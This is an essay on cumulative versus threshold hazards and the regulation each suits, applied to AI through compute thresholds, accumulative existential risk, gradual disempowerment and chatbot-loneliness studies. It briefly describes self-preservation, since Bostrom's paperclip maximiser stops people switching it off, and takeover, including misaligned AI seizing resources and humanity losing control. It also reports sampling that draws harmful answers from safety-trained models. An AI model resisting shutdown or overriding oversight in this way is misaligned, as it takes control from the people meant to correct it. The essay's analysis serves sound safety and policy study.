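# Cumulative and threshold hazards from AI, and the regulation each calls for

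## What are cumulative hazards and threshold hazards?

A cumulative hazard is a source of harm that grows with the total amount of an activity, though each contribution does little or nothing by itself. Carbon dioxide is the standard example. One car journey has no detectable effect on the climate, but a century of journeys, furnaces and power stations has warmed the planet. A threshold hazard is a source of harm that is absent or slight until a system passes some level of capability, and severe above it. Nuclear material is the standard example. A small lump of enriched uranium does very little, but a somewhat larger one can sustain a chain reaction that kills the people in the room.

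Artificial intelligence (AI) may pose hazards of both kinds. The remedies that lawmakers and researchers propose for it include taxes and emissions caps, which governments developed for pollution, and licences, which governments developed for things like reactors and medicines. A rule that works on one kind of hazard can be nearly useless against the other. A limit on the world's total uranium would not stop one person from assembling a critical mass. Inspecting each car for the point at which its exhaust endangers the climate would also fail, because no single car reaches such a point.

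### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, exposure, harm and risk, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Exposure is contact between the hazard and whoever it might hurt. Harm is the damage itself, which *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law* (Lin, 2006) defines as a setback to human interests that a community's norms treat as significant. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is, given the exposure. A sealed drum of solvent in a locked warehouse is a hazard, but it carries little risk because almost no one is exposed to it. If someone pours the solvent into a well, the hazard is the same, but the risk is far higher because more people may be exposed.

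*Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, a public guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), divides risk assessment into four steps. Assessors identify the hazard by asking whether an agent can cause a given illness. They then establish the relationship between dose and response, estimate how much of the agent people take in, and combine these findings into a judgement about risk.

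A dose-response curve plots the likelihood or severity of harm against the dose. A regulator's response depends mostly on the curve's shape near zero, where evidence is thinnest because animal experiments usually involve much higher doses than people encounter. Assessors have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and EPA uses two curve shapes to do this.

A threshold hazard has a safe level, meaning the body can tolerate any dose up to some finite amount with essentially no chance of a toxic effect. To estimate that level, assessors take the highest dose at which a study found no adverse effect and divide it by safety factors, generally ten for possible differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, EPA would regard 50 / 100 = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day as unlikely to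 harm people.

The other shape has no safe level. Assessors draw a straight line from the lowest well-supported point in the data down to the origin, so that every dose, however small, carries some risk:

Cancer risk = exposure × slope of the line

Suppose the slope is 0.01 per unit of daily dose and a person takes in 0.001 units a day. That person's extra lifetime risk of cancer is one in 100,000, which is too small to notice. In a city of a million people with the same exposure, the expected number of extra cancers is ten, but doctors couldn't tell which cases the exposure caused. EPA uses the straight line for carcinogens by default when it knows too little about how the substance causes cancer.

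Researchers disagree about how far the straight line should extend. A committee of the US National Research Council had proposed options that would often, in practice, treat a population as having no safe level even for illnesses other than cancer. People differ, the argument goes, and in a large enough population somebody is always so close to falling ill that a tiny extra dose is enough to cause it. Each individual can then have a safe level while the population has none. Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, reply that variation among people stretches the curve out without straightening it, and that errors in measuring exposure can make a true threshold look like a straight line. They want each case decided by its biological mechanism. One of them worked for Dow Chemical and others for a consultancy, which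 is a reason to read them with some care, though their point about measurement error can be judged on its merits.

### Harm from a stock

A dose-response curve takes the dose as given. With many pollutants the dose has a history, because what people breathe or drink this year depends on what others released decades ago. The stock is what has built up from past contributions and not yet decayed. Its arithmetic fits on one line:

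S(t+1) = (1 − d) S(t) + e(t)

Here S(t) is the stock in year t, e(t) is the amount people add that year, and d is the share of the stock that decays each year. The table compares a pollutant that decays by 5% a year with one that never decays. In both cases, the stock starts at zero and people add 10 units a year.

| After | Stock if d = 5% | Stock if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 10 |
| 10 years | 80 | 100 |
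| 20 years | 128 | 200 |
| 50 years | 185 | 500 |
| 100 years | 199 | 1,000 |

With 5% decay, the stock levels off at 200, where the 5% that decays each year equals the 10 units that people add. If S is the same this year and next, then S = (1 − d)S + e, which gives S = e / d = 10 / 0.05 = 200. With no decay, the stock rises by 10 a year for as long as the activity lasts.

If additions are halved to 5 a year, the decaying stock falls gradually towards 100, with half of the adjustment complete in about 14 years. The same cut halves the speed at which the permanent pollutant builds up, but its stock keeps rising until additions reach zero, and even then it doesn't fall. Carbon dioxide has no single decay rate d, because oceans and plants take up part of what people emit within decades, while some of the rest stays in the air for thousands of years. For most policy purposes, it behaves more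 like the permanent pollutant.

The harm in any year depends on the stock, S, and the marginal damage is the extra harm from one more unit of the activity. One of a million equal contributors supplies a millionth of the stock, so the marginal damage of its activity is too small for a person to perceive. It would be a mistake to conclude that such contributions don't matter, but the US government came close to doing so in February 2026. EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from motor vehicles endanger the public and ended the federal standards based on it. The agency mainly argued that it lacked legal authority, but it added that even eliminating the emissions of every vehicle on US roads would lower global temperature by only about 0.013°C in 2050 and 0.037°C in 2100, which it considered too little to be material.

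Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA's Claim* counters these figures with others. EPA expects the same vehicles to emit 1,630 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2027, which is about 4% of the world's total and more than the total emissions of all but four countries. At the agency's 2023 estimate of the damage per ton, those emissions would cause roughly $415 billion in damage a year. The critics belong to a centre that had opposed the rule, but their figures for emissions and damage are the agency's. Their best point is that a test that clears a source because its share is small would clear nearly every sector in the world, even though those sectors together cause the whole problem.

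### Harm from crossing a line

For a threshold hazard, the useful quantity is the capability x of a single system. The damage D(x) it can do is close to zero when x is below some level x* and large when x is above it.

In nuclear material, the capability is sustaining a chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump, so many neutrons escape through the surface that the reaction dies out. Physicists track this with a multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Starting from 1,000 fissions, a factor of 0.9 gives an expected 0.03 fissions after a hundred generations, so the reaction has effectively ended. A factor of 1.1 gives about 14 million, and the number is still growing. A modest change in the amount of metal can move the factor from one side of 1 to the other.

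The critical mass threshold depends on the material's density, shape, purity, enrichment and temperature, and on what surrounds it. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so a quantity that is harmless as a thin sheet can go critical as a ball. Engineers therefore control the metal's arrangement as well as its quantity.

Separate pieces of a threshold hazard do not add up. Ten small lumps of fissile metal in ten distant buildings do nothing, but the same metal in one place may cause a disaster. A ton of carbon dioxide, by contrast, does the same damage whether it comes from one chimney or a thousand. Checking whether separate amounts add up is the most practical way to tell the two kinds of hazard apart. It is more reliable than looking at the shape of the damage curve, because a cumulative hazard can also have a safe level, or a tipping point beyond which the damage jumps.

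### Why restrict an act that harms nobody?

Cumulative hazards raise a difficulty for anyone who accepts the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859) and which holds that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed the problem in *Harm to Others* (1984) under the name of accumulative harm. Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* (1995) restates the definition as a harm that many people's actions bring about when no single person's action is sufficient to cause it. Car exhaust is the stock example. A motorist can truthfully say that her exhaust has never made anyone ill, but the emissions of many cars can build up to an unhealthy level.

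If the law could restrict only acts that are harmful on their own, it could restrict none of the contributions to a cumulative harm, and the harm would still occur in full. Meylan-Stevenson (2025), in *Liberty, Harm, and Health*, a doctoral thesis on air pollution, describes ways to avoid this. On a contributory reading of Mill, which Kernohan proposed in 1993, the state may also interfere with an act that is part of an accumulative activity that harms others. Meylan-Stevenson goes further and holds that the state may interfere whenever doing so prevents harm, even if the party it restrains did not contribute to that harm. This broader reading gives the state considerable power, so he relies on a separate weighing of costs and benefits to limit it.

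That weighing is needed on any reading. Lin compares the harm principle to a rule of jurisdiction, which determines what society may regulate but not whether it should. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* points out that Feinberg himself attached conditions about whether a prohibition would be effective and how much it would compromise other values. For accumulative harms, the harm principle also does not determine who must cut back or by how much. Kernohan uses justice and efficiency to settle the particular duties. In practice a legislature sets the shares, and a driver whose car fails the emissions test has broken a rule without having injured anyone.

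Blame is harder to assign than duties. Kagan (2011) describes a puzzle for people who judge acts by their consequences: the results are bad if enough people do the act, yet it seems to make no difference whether any given person does it. Kagan answers that some contribution must trigger a harm. If every thousandth contribution triggers a harm equal to a thousand people's shares, each contributor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering it, and the expected harm of contributing is one full share. Each person therefore has a reason to hold back, but a court still can't identify the culprit, since nobody knows whose contribution was the thousandth.

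Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, describe the same gap as a problem of proof, because an environmental agency can often measure the total harm from pollution much more easily than the harm from each polluter. Responsibility also depends on what sort of group did the polluting. Meylan-Stevenson, following the philosopher Peter French, notes that commuters on the road are a collection of individuals with no joint decisions to answer for, while a haulage company has rules, officers and a capacity to decide. Kernohan adds that the ordinary language of rights works well enough when pollution has a single source. Threshold hazards tend to have an identifiable owner of that sort, so it is usually easier to say who is responsible.

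### The two definitions in AI

For AI, a cumulative hazard is harm that depends on total use. Suppose, as an illustration, that S is the amount of convincing but false machine-written text in circulation, e is the amount all the world's AI systems add in a year, and d is the share that readers and editors correct or forget. No single chatbot answer adds much to S, and it makes little difference which company's chatbot produced it.

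A threshold hazard in AI is harm that depends on what a single system can do, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided. A thousand chatbots that cannot do this are no more dangerous in this respect than one, unless somebody finds a way to make them work together. Similarly, lumps of uranium that are too small to sustain a chain reaction separately can sustain one when pushed together.

Discussion of threshold hazards centres on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Developers and governments judge these models partly by capability evaluations, which test whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. A capability threshold is a stated ability at which stricter safeguards become mandatory. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse of an ability, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it,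 or protecting its files from theft.

Lawmakers have often preferred something simpler to measure. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can serve as a trigger, the measurable fact that brings a legal duty into force. Under the European Union's AI Act, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and it becomes less reliable over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that models below a fixed threshold would become more likely to have dangerous capabilities as training methods improved. It also stressed how hard it is to predict when a given capability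 will appear, so a regulator may not know where x* lies until a model has passed it.

A model's capability to cause harm is different from the risk that it will. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes thresholds based on training compute, model capabilities, and the likelihood and severity of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, meaning the harm that a model adds to what people could already do without it. That harm depends on how the model is released as well as on the model itself. The same model is less dangerous when offered through a monitored service that checks its customers than when released as a file that anyone can download.

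A cap limits the total amount of an activity without setting who does how much of it. Governments usually divide the cap into permits that add up to the limit. A licence is official permission that a developer must hold before training, using or releasing a particular model. The authority that grants it assesses one system at a time, and the licence itself does not limit how many systems there are or how heavily people use them.

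## Can a hazard be both at once?

Many hazards mix the two kinds. A bank can run down its reserves for years without trouble and then fail in a day. A country that builds enough reactors, each with a tiny yearly chance of meltdown, should expect a meltdown eventually. Such mixtures make it harder to choose between a cap and a licence.

### A stock with a tipping point

An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), treats it as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that this view has dominated discussion of AI and leaves out another way such a catastrophe could happen.

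Kasirzadeh calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis. On this view, the danger comes from an artificial superintelligence, a system more intelligent than people, which abruptly wipes out humanity or leaves it unable to recover. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. A superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible stops people from switching it off and takes over the world's resources, because both steps help it make paperclips. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, a single system starts the disruption, which spreads everywhere through the system's links to modern infrastructure. Nothing counteracts this, since each resource the system gains makes it better at gaining the next.

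Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, starts from harms that people usually discuss under AI ethics, such as misinformation and surveillance. In it, many small disruptions wear down the resilience of economies and governments until a triggering event causes a collapse from which they cannot recover. She describes the steps using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. A perturbation, such as a small error by a trading algorithm, propagates when other firms' algorithms react to it. This sets off a cascade, in which each failure overloads something else or feeds back and enlarges the original fault. Finally, the whole system undergoes a transition, shifting abruptly to a different state, as a glass shatters under slowly increasing pressure.

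Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Societies are still functioning when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust what they read resist efforts to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, while governments are too busy with crises at home to respond together.

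The accumulative hypothesis is a threshold claim, since the process it describes ends in a trigger. Kasirzadeh describes small risks "eventually surpassing critical thresholds", which are tipping points in the damage society has accumulated. Her hypothesis does not require any single system to pass a capability threshold.

In a toy model, a society's resilience starts at 100, AI-driven disruptions remove 5 points a year, and a shock of size 30 causes collapse only when resilience is below 30. The society survives such a shock in year 10, when its resilience is 50, but collapses under an identical one in year 15, when its resilience is 25.

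The MISTER scenario mixes the two kinds of hazard more than the hypothesis does. An attack on the power grids of three continents takes a highly capable attacker, and earlier in the story small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both are threshold hazards, and either might do enormous damage even to a society with healthy institutions. The scenario therefore works better as an illustration of how the two kinds of hazard can make each other worse than as a case for accumulation alone.

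A defender of Ord could also say that the cyberattack is the decisive moment. That is accurate, but anyone who relied on it would try to stop cyberattacks and ignore the years of erosion. Nuclear weapons can also be described both ways, because countries stockpile warheads gradually but a nuclear war could start in minutes. Ord contrasts the danger of nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with that of climate change, which builds up from the small effects of everyone's choices. Kasirzadeh counts the steady build-up of nuclear arsenals as an accumulative danger, because each addition slightly raises the risk of war.

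Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's societies are far more tightly connected, as the worldwide disruption from COVID-19 showed. That explains why a crisis would spread, but not why people could never recover from it. The second objection is that the model is too complex to predict anything. She replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor for warning signs, and proposes a network of sector regulators that share data, alongside central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks. However, she leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work, and without them a regulator could not tell how close a country was to collapse.

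### Many small chances of one disaster

Use and disaster can also be linked by simple probability. Suppose a system is capable of causing a disaster and each deployment has a chance p of doing so. If the deployments are independent, each one avoids disaster with probability 1 − p, and all n of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. This gives:

Chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 0.1%.

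| Deployments (n) | Expected number of disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

Repeated deployment therefore makes a threshold hazard accumulate, but only after a system has crossed the threshold. Below the threshold, p is zero, so the risk is zero for any n. Capability determines p and use determines n. Cutting either tenfold lowers the 63% risk to 9.5%, so better safeguards and fewer deployments can substitute for each other.

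Carbon dioxide emissions build up, but 999 safe deployments leave no damage behind, and the next one is exactly as risky as the first. The calculation also depends heavily on the risks of each deployment being independent. Suppose the 0.1% is the chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would cause a disaster the first time anyone used it. The risk would then be 0.1% whether the model was deployed once or a thousand times. Copies of a model share their flaws, so the true risk may be well below the figures in the table.

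Experiments on language models show how much repetition can matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available, safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when the researchers took one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at each step. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. One request was for help writing a deceptive email to get someone's banking details. That is far from a catastrophe, but repetition would also make a harmful answer to a worse request more likely.

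Angell and colleagues also give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63% by the formula above, because some days would have several and others none.

Some queries are riskier than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, give each query its own probability of failure. They multiply together the chances that each query passes safely and subtract the result from 1 to get the chance of at least one failure. The few riskiest queries often contribute much of the total. The researchers found that the risk of the worst query grows predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can extrapolate from a small test to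 a large deployment. Their misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is useful before a release, but a tenfold increase in per-query risk can raise the chance of at least one failure from 9.5% to 63%.

### A threshold that moves

Whether an ability is dangerous depends on the defences it meets. Let x* be the ability an attacker needs to break into a hospital's network. x* rises if the hospital updates its software and falls if it loses its security staff. If x* falls, a model that could not have broken in last year may succeed this year without having improved. Even if an authority tested the model correctly before licensing it, the result would then be out of date.

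Vredenburgh (2025) gives an example from finance in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*. Decades of deregulation led banks to keep less cash in reserve. For a long time this did no visible harm, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, and such shortfalls did not prompt stricter rules. Once reserves fell far enough, a shock that the system would previously have absorbed could bring it down, so the earlier absence of failures had been poor evidence of safety. Central banks now use stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for social systems exposed to AI.

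Defences can also improve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses the term "cultural antibodies" for the resistance that societies build up to new dangers, as when people slowly learned to be wary of mass spam and online radicalisation. The same ability to deceive people might therefore be above x* when a model is released and below it a few years later.

A cumulative hazard can create a threshold hazard by lowering the threshold. If years of machine-written falsehoods reduce public trust in official warnings, an attacker needs less skill to cause a panic.

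### A capability gain that speeds up an ordinary harm

More capable AI can also make an existing harm build up faster without enabling a new kind of attack. Suppose the stock of machine-written falsehoods behaves like the decaying pollutant described earlier, which levelled off at 200 units. If better models double the output to 20 units a year and make the falsehoods harder to spot, so that only 2.5% of the stock disappears each year, it levels off at 20 / 0.025 = 800. That is four times as high, though no system has crossed a capability threshold. If public debate broke down at 500, the better models would have pushed society past a tipping point it would otherwise never have reached.

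Kulveit and colleagues expect this sort of acceleration in culture. Companies already use experiments and recommendation algorithms to make content more addictive. More capable systems could search for psychological weaknesses more systematically, and produce more compelling conspiracy theories faster than societies can develop resistance to them. In the stock equation, e would rise while d lagged behind.

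### Gradual disempowerment

Cultural acceleration is one part of a larger argument. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. They reason in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
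2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Lost influence in one area leads to losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that let them replace more.
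6. If the systems drift away from human interests together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to survive.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. People can influence what is produced because they earn money by taking part in production. Governments need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. The obvious remedy, having the government share out the profits from AI, would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

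The outcome could be relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but have little say, or absolute disempowerment, in which AI outbids them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs. Competition drives the process either way, because a company that insists on close human supervision may lose to one that doesn't.

Gradual loss of control to AI would have a cumulative cause, because each decision to hand a task to AI makes little difference by itself. Capability matters too, since companies have little reason to hand work to systems that do it worse than people. The final loss of control would be a tipping point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so heavy dependence on AI need not lead to permanent disempowerment. *AI Researchers Must Help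 Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that people may not notice their influence declining until they have already ceded authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a possible intermediate stage, in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone even though the teams' output fits human values less well.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose control. If AI did all the work, income would go to the people who own capital, and AI could invest it for them. He agrees that wealth and power might end up in very few hands. But the heads of the leading states and AI companies are a small group, and with truthful AI advisers they would see the danger coming and could agree to prevent it. He thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their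 developers or users do not share. He allows for scenarios without misalignment but guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond.

The disempowerment paper's authors replied in the comments under Davidson's essay that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that someone who has savings but cannot earn a wage has nothing to fall back on if the state takes the savings. Formal power can also become empty. British officials still collect customs duties in the King's name, for example, but he has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their powers through rebellion, and in one case execution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The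 paper's authors also objected that Davidson examined the economy in isolation, when their main worry was that losses in different areas reinforce one another. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes researchers who accept the argument about jobs but balk at its implications for states and culture.

Davidson tried to strengthen the case himself by imagining that people come to see handing resources to AI as acceptable, and prefer AI products that flatter them to ones that warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. His point about having time to respond holds only if each step is reversible. If every round of delegation makes the next harder to undo, people could lose the ability to reverse course while conditions still seemed good.

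Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that feedback in the scenarios of both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh only ever makes matters worse. He argues that people organise against technologies that threaten them, as English textile workers did when they smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and that countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds. Leaving out resistance is like setting d to zero in the stock equation, so that the stock never levels off. That is a serious omission, but the textile workers did not stop the machines, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest even less effective.

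### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the danger from AI by listing the ways humanity might survive it, which they call survival stories. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI emerges, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity. Disaster requires all four to fail. If each independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%.

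Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that the layers are weaker than they look. A technical plateau would stop the arrival of a superintelligence, but it would not stop the spread of existing AI through finance, government and the military, which is what an accumulative catastrophe requires. The case for a cultural plateau is also weaker. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a serious accident could rally support for a ban. But as her bank example shows, a weakening system can absorb shocks until it is close to collapse, so an accident that gives a useful warning may never come.

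Accumulation also makes the precautionary principle hard to apply. Under the principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Each decision to build a slightly more advanced system adds so little risk that the principle permits it, but the whole series might carry enough risk to be forbidden. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, says the principle does not specify whether to judge each decision or the series. She thinks the same problem affects decisive risks. If each deployment has a 0.1% chance of causing disaster, a regulator could approve a thousand of them one at a time, each on reasonable grounds, and end up with a 63% chance of disaster.

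Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) say in *AI Survival Stories – Responses to Critics* that their model covers accumulative risks because it looks thousands of years ahead. If weak AI systems led to human extinction over several centuries, they would count as powerful enough to threaten humanity, and the world would never have been on a technical plateau. The model then covers accumulative risks by definition, but a plateau becomes hard to recognise. Even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, nobody could say whether humanity had reached safety without knowing what centuries of using it would do.

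Cappelen and colleagues answer that a far-sighted decision-maker applying the precautionary principle would consider that this year's development makes next year's harder to stop. At some point the accumulated risk would exceed what the principle allows, even if nobody could identify the exact moment. They accept that actual politics may not work this way. A regulator would need to set the limit on total risk in advance, because no single application will seem risky enough to refuse.

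Cappelen and colleagues also point out that "decisive" and "accumulative" describe how a catastrophe arrives, not what it consists of. It helps to make a similar distinction for AI hazards in general, between what drives the harm and the shape of the damage. The table sorts examples by both. Some hazards belong in more than one cell. Repeated deployment of a dangerous system, for example, combines capability with use. A change in defences can also move a hazard from one cell to another.

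| | Damage rises smoothly | Damage rises in a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Harm driven by total use | Machine-written falsehoods that gradually crowd out reliable information | The collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis; the point in gradual disempowerment after which people cannot regain influence |
| Harm driven by one system's capability | Scams that become slightly more convincing with each improvement to a model | A major cyberattack that a system can carry out unaided; a superintelligence that seizes control |

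## Which AI harms build up through ordinary use?

Three questions help to identify a harm that builds up: whether it grows with total use, whether it fades when use falls, and whether anyone can see it in a single use. The harm from carbon dioxide grows with total use, hardly fades when use falls, and can't be seen in a single use.

The decay rate, d, measures how quickly a harm fades. If the loneliness that chatbots cause wore off within weeks of people stopping, a society that had overused them could recover quickly. If it lasted for years, waiting for proof before acting would do much more harm. Visibility also matters, because few people sue over a harm they can't detect. A legal system that relies on compensation after the fact therefore tends to leave scattered victims with nothing, as the legal research group LawAI warns in *Mapping AI Policy*.

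Any loneliness caused by chatbots depends mostly on a person's own total use, whereas air pollution depends on everyone's combined emissions. The national harm is therefore the sum of millions of small, separate harms.

On present evidence, machine-written text online and carbon dioxide from AI's electricity use best fit the pattern of a harm that accumulates and persists. Loneliness looks at least partly reversible. Lasting damage to learning and employment remains unproven.

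| Possible harm | Grows with total use? | Fades when use falls? | Visible in a single use? | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and attachment to chatbots | Probably, within one person | Loneliness does, in part | No | A brief lift in mood |
| Weaker learning | When AI does the student's work | Unknown | Rarely | Better test scores in some trials |
| Sameness of writing and ideas | Yes, in experiments | Not within a month, in one small experiment | No | Individual stories improve |
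| Machine-written text online | Yes | Slowly, because pages stay up | Sometimes | Faster writing |
| Lost jobs | Unproven | Unknown | Only when an employer blames AI | Faster work, and jobs building data centres |
| Carbon dioxide from electricity | Yes | Not for centuries | No | Depends on what people do with the AI |

### Companionship and loneliness

The polling company Gallup and Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study reported in November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. People who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. About 93% of the sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of the companion users must have as well.

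Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell whether lonely young people turn to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. Loneliness could be much more common among AI companion users than among other young people even if chatbots had no effect on it. For example, if 300 of 1,000 young people were lonely, and half of them tried an AI companion compared with a quarter of the other 700, there would be 325 users, about the share Gallup found. Of those users, 46% would be lonely, compared with 22% of everyone else.

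Many things besides online habits could affect young people's wellbeing. The New York news site FingerLakes1 reported in *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) that home safety, household finances and supportive relationships had stronger links to wellbeing than online habits did.

Following the same people over time helps a little, because it shows whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and recorded major life events. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), talking to chatbots did not make people less lonely.

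In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, heavily engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. The effects were small. A user one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above average in chatbot intensity was about 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people, and the resulting difference in wellbeing was only about 0.02. Nearly two-thirds of the original users had dropped out by the second survey, and the link may arise because unhappy people were more likely to keep chatting.

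Once Zhang and colleagues accounted for how much people were using chatbots at the second survey, use a year earlier had no significant link to wellbeing. That is roughly what one would expect from a harm that fades.

Experiments can show which way cause runs, but only for whatever the researchers assign at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomised whether people typed or talked, and what they talked about. People who spent longer using ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to spend, so this finding has the same weakness as Gallup's. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was also no group without one to compare them with.

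*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared two groups over 21 days. One group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, and the other played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on dose. The researchers identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to befriending the user, then added or subtracted it to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to effusively warm. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people each had a single conversation.

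Warm versions of the AI were at first 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for warm ones. Kirk and colleagues call this a gap between liking and wanting. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, they expect one more person to want the AI more while liking it less. Four weeks with a warm version had no measurable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing.

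A single conversation with a warm version of a chatbot had no detectable effect a month later on people's wish for AI companionship, while four weeks of conversations increased it, so attachment seems to build up invisibly. Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the warmest version put people off. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so companies could make their chatbots considerably warmer before users were put off.

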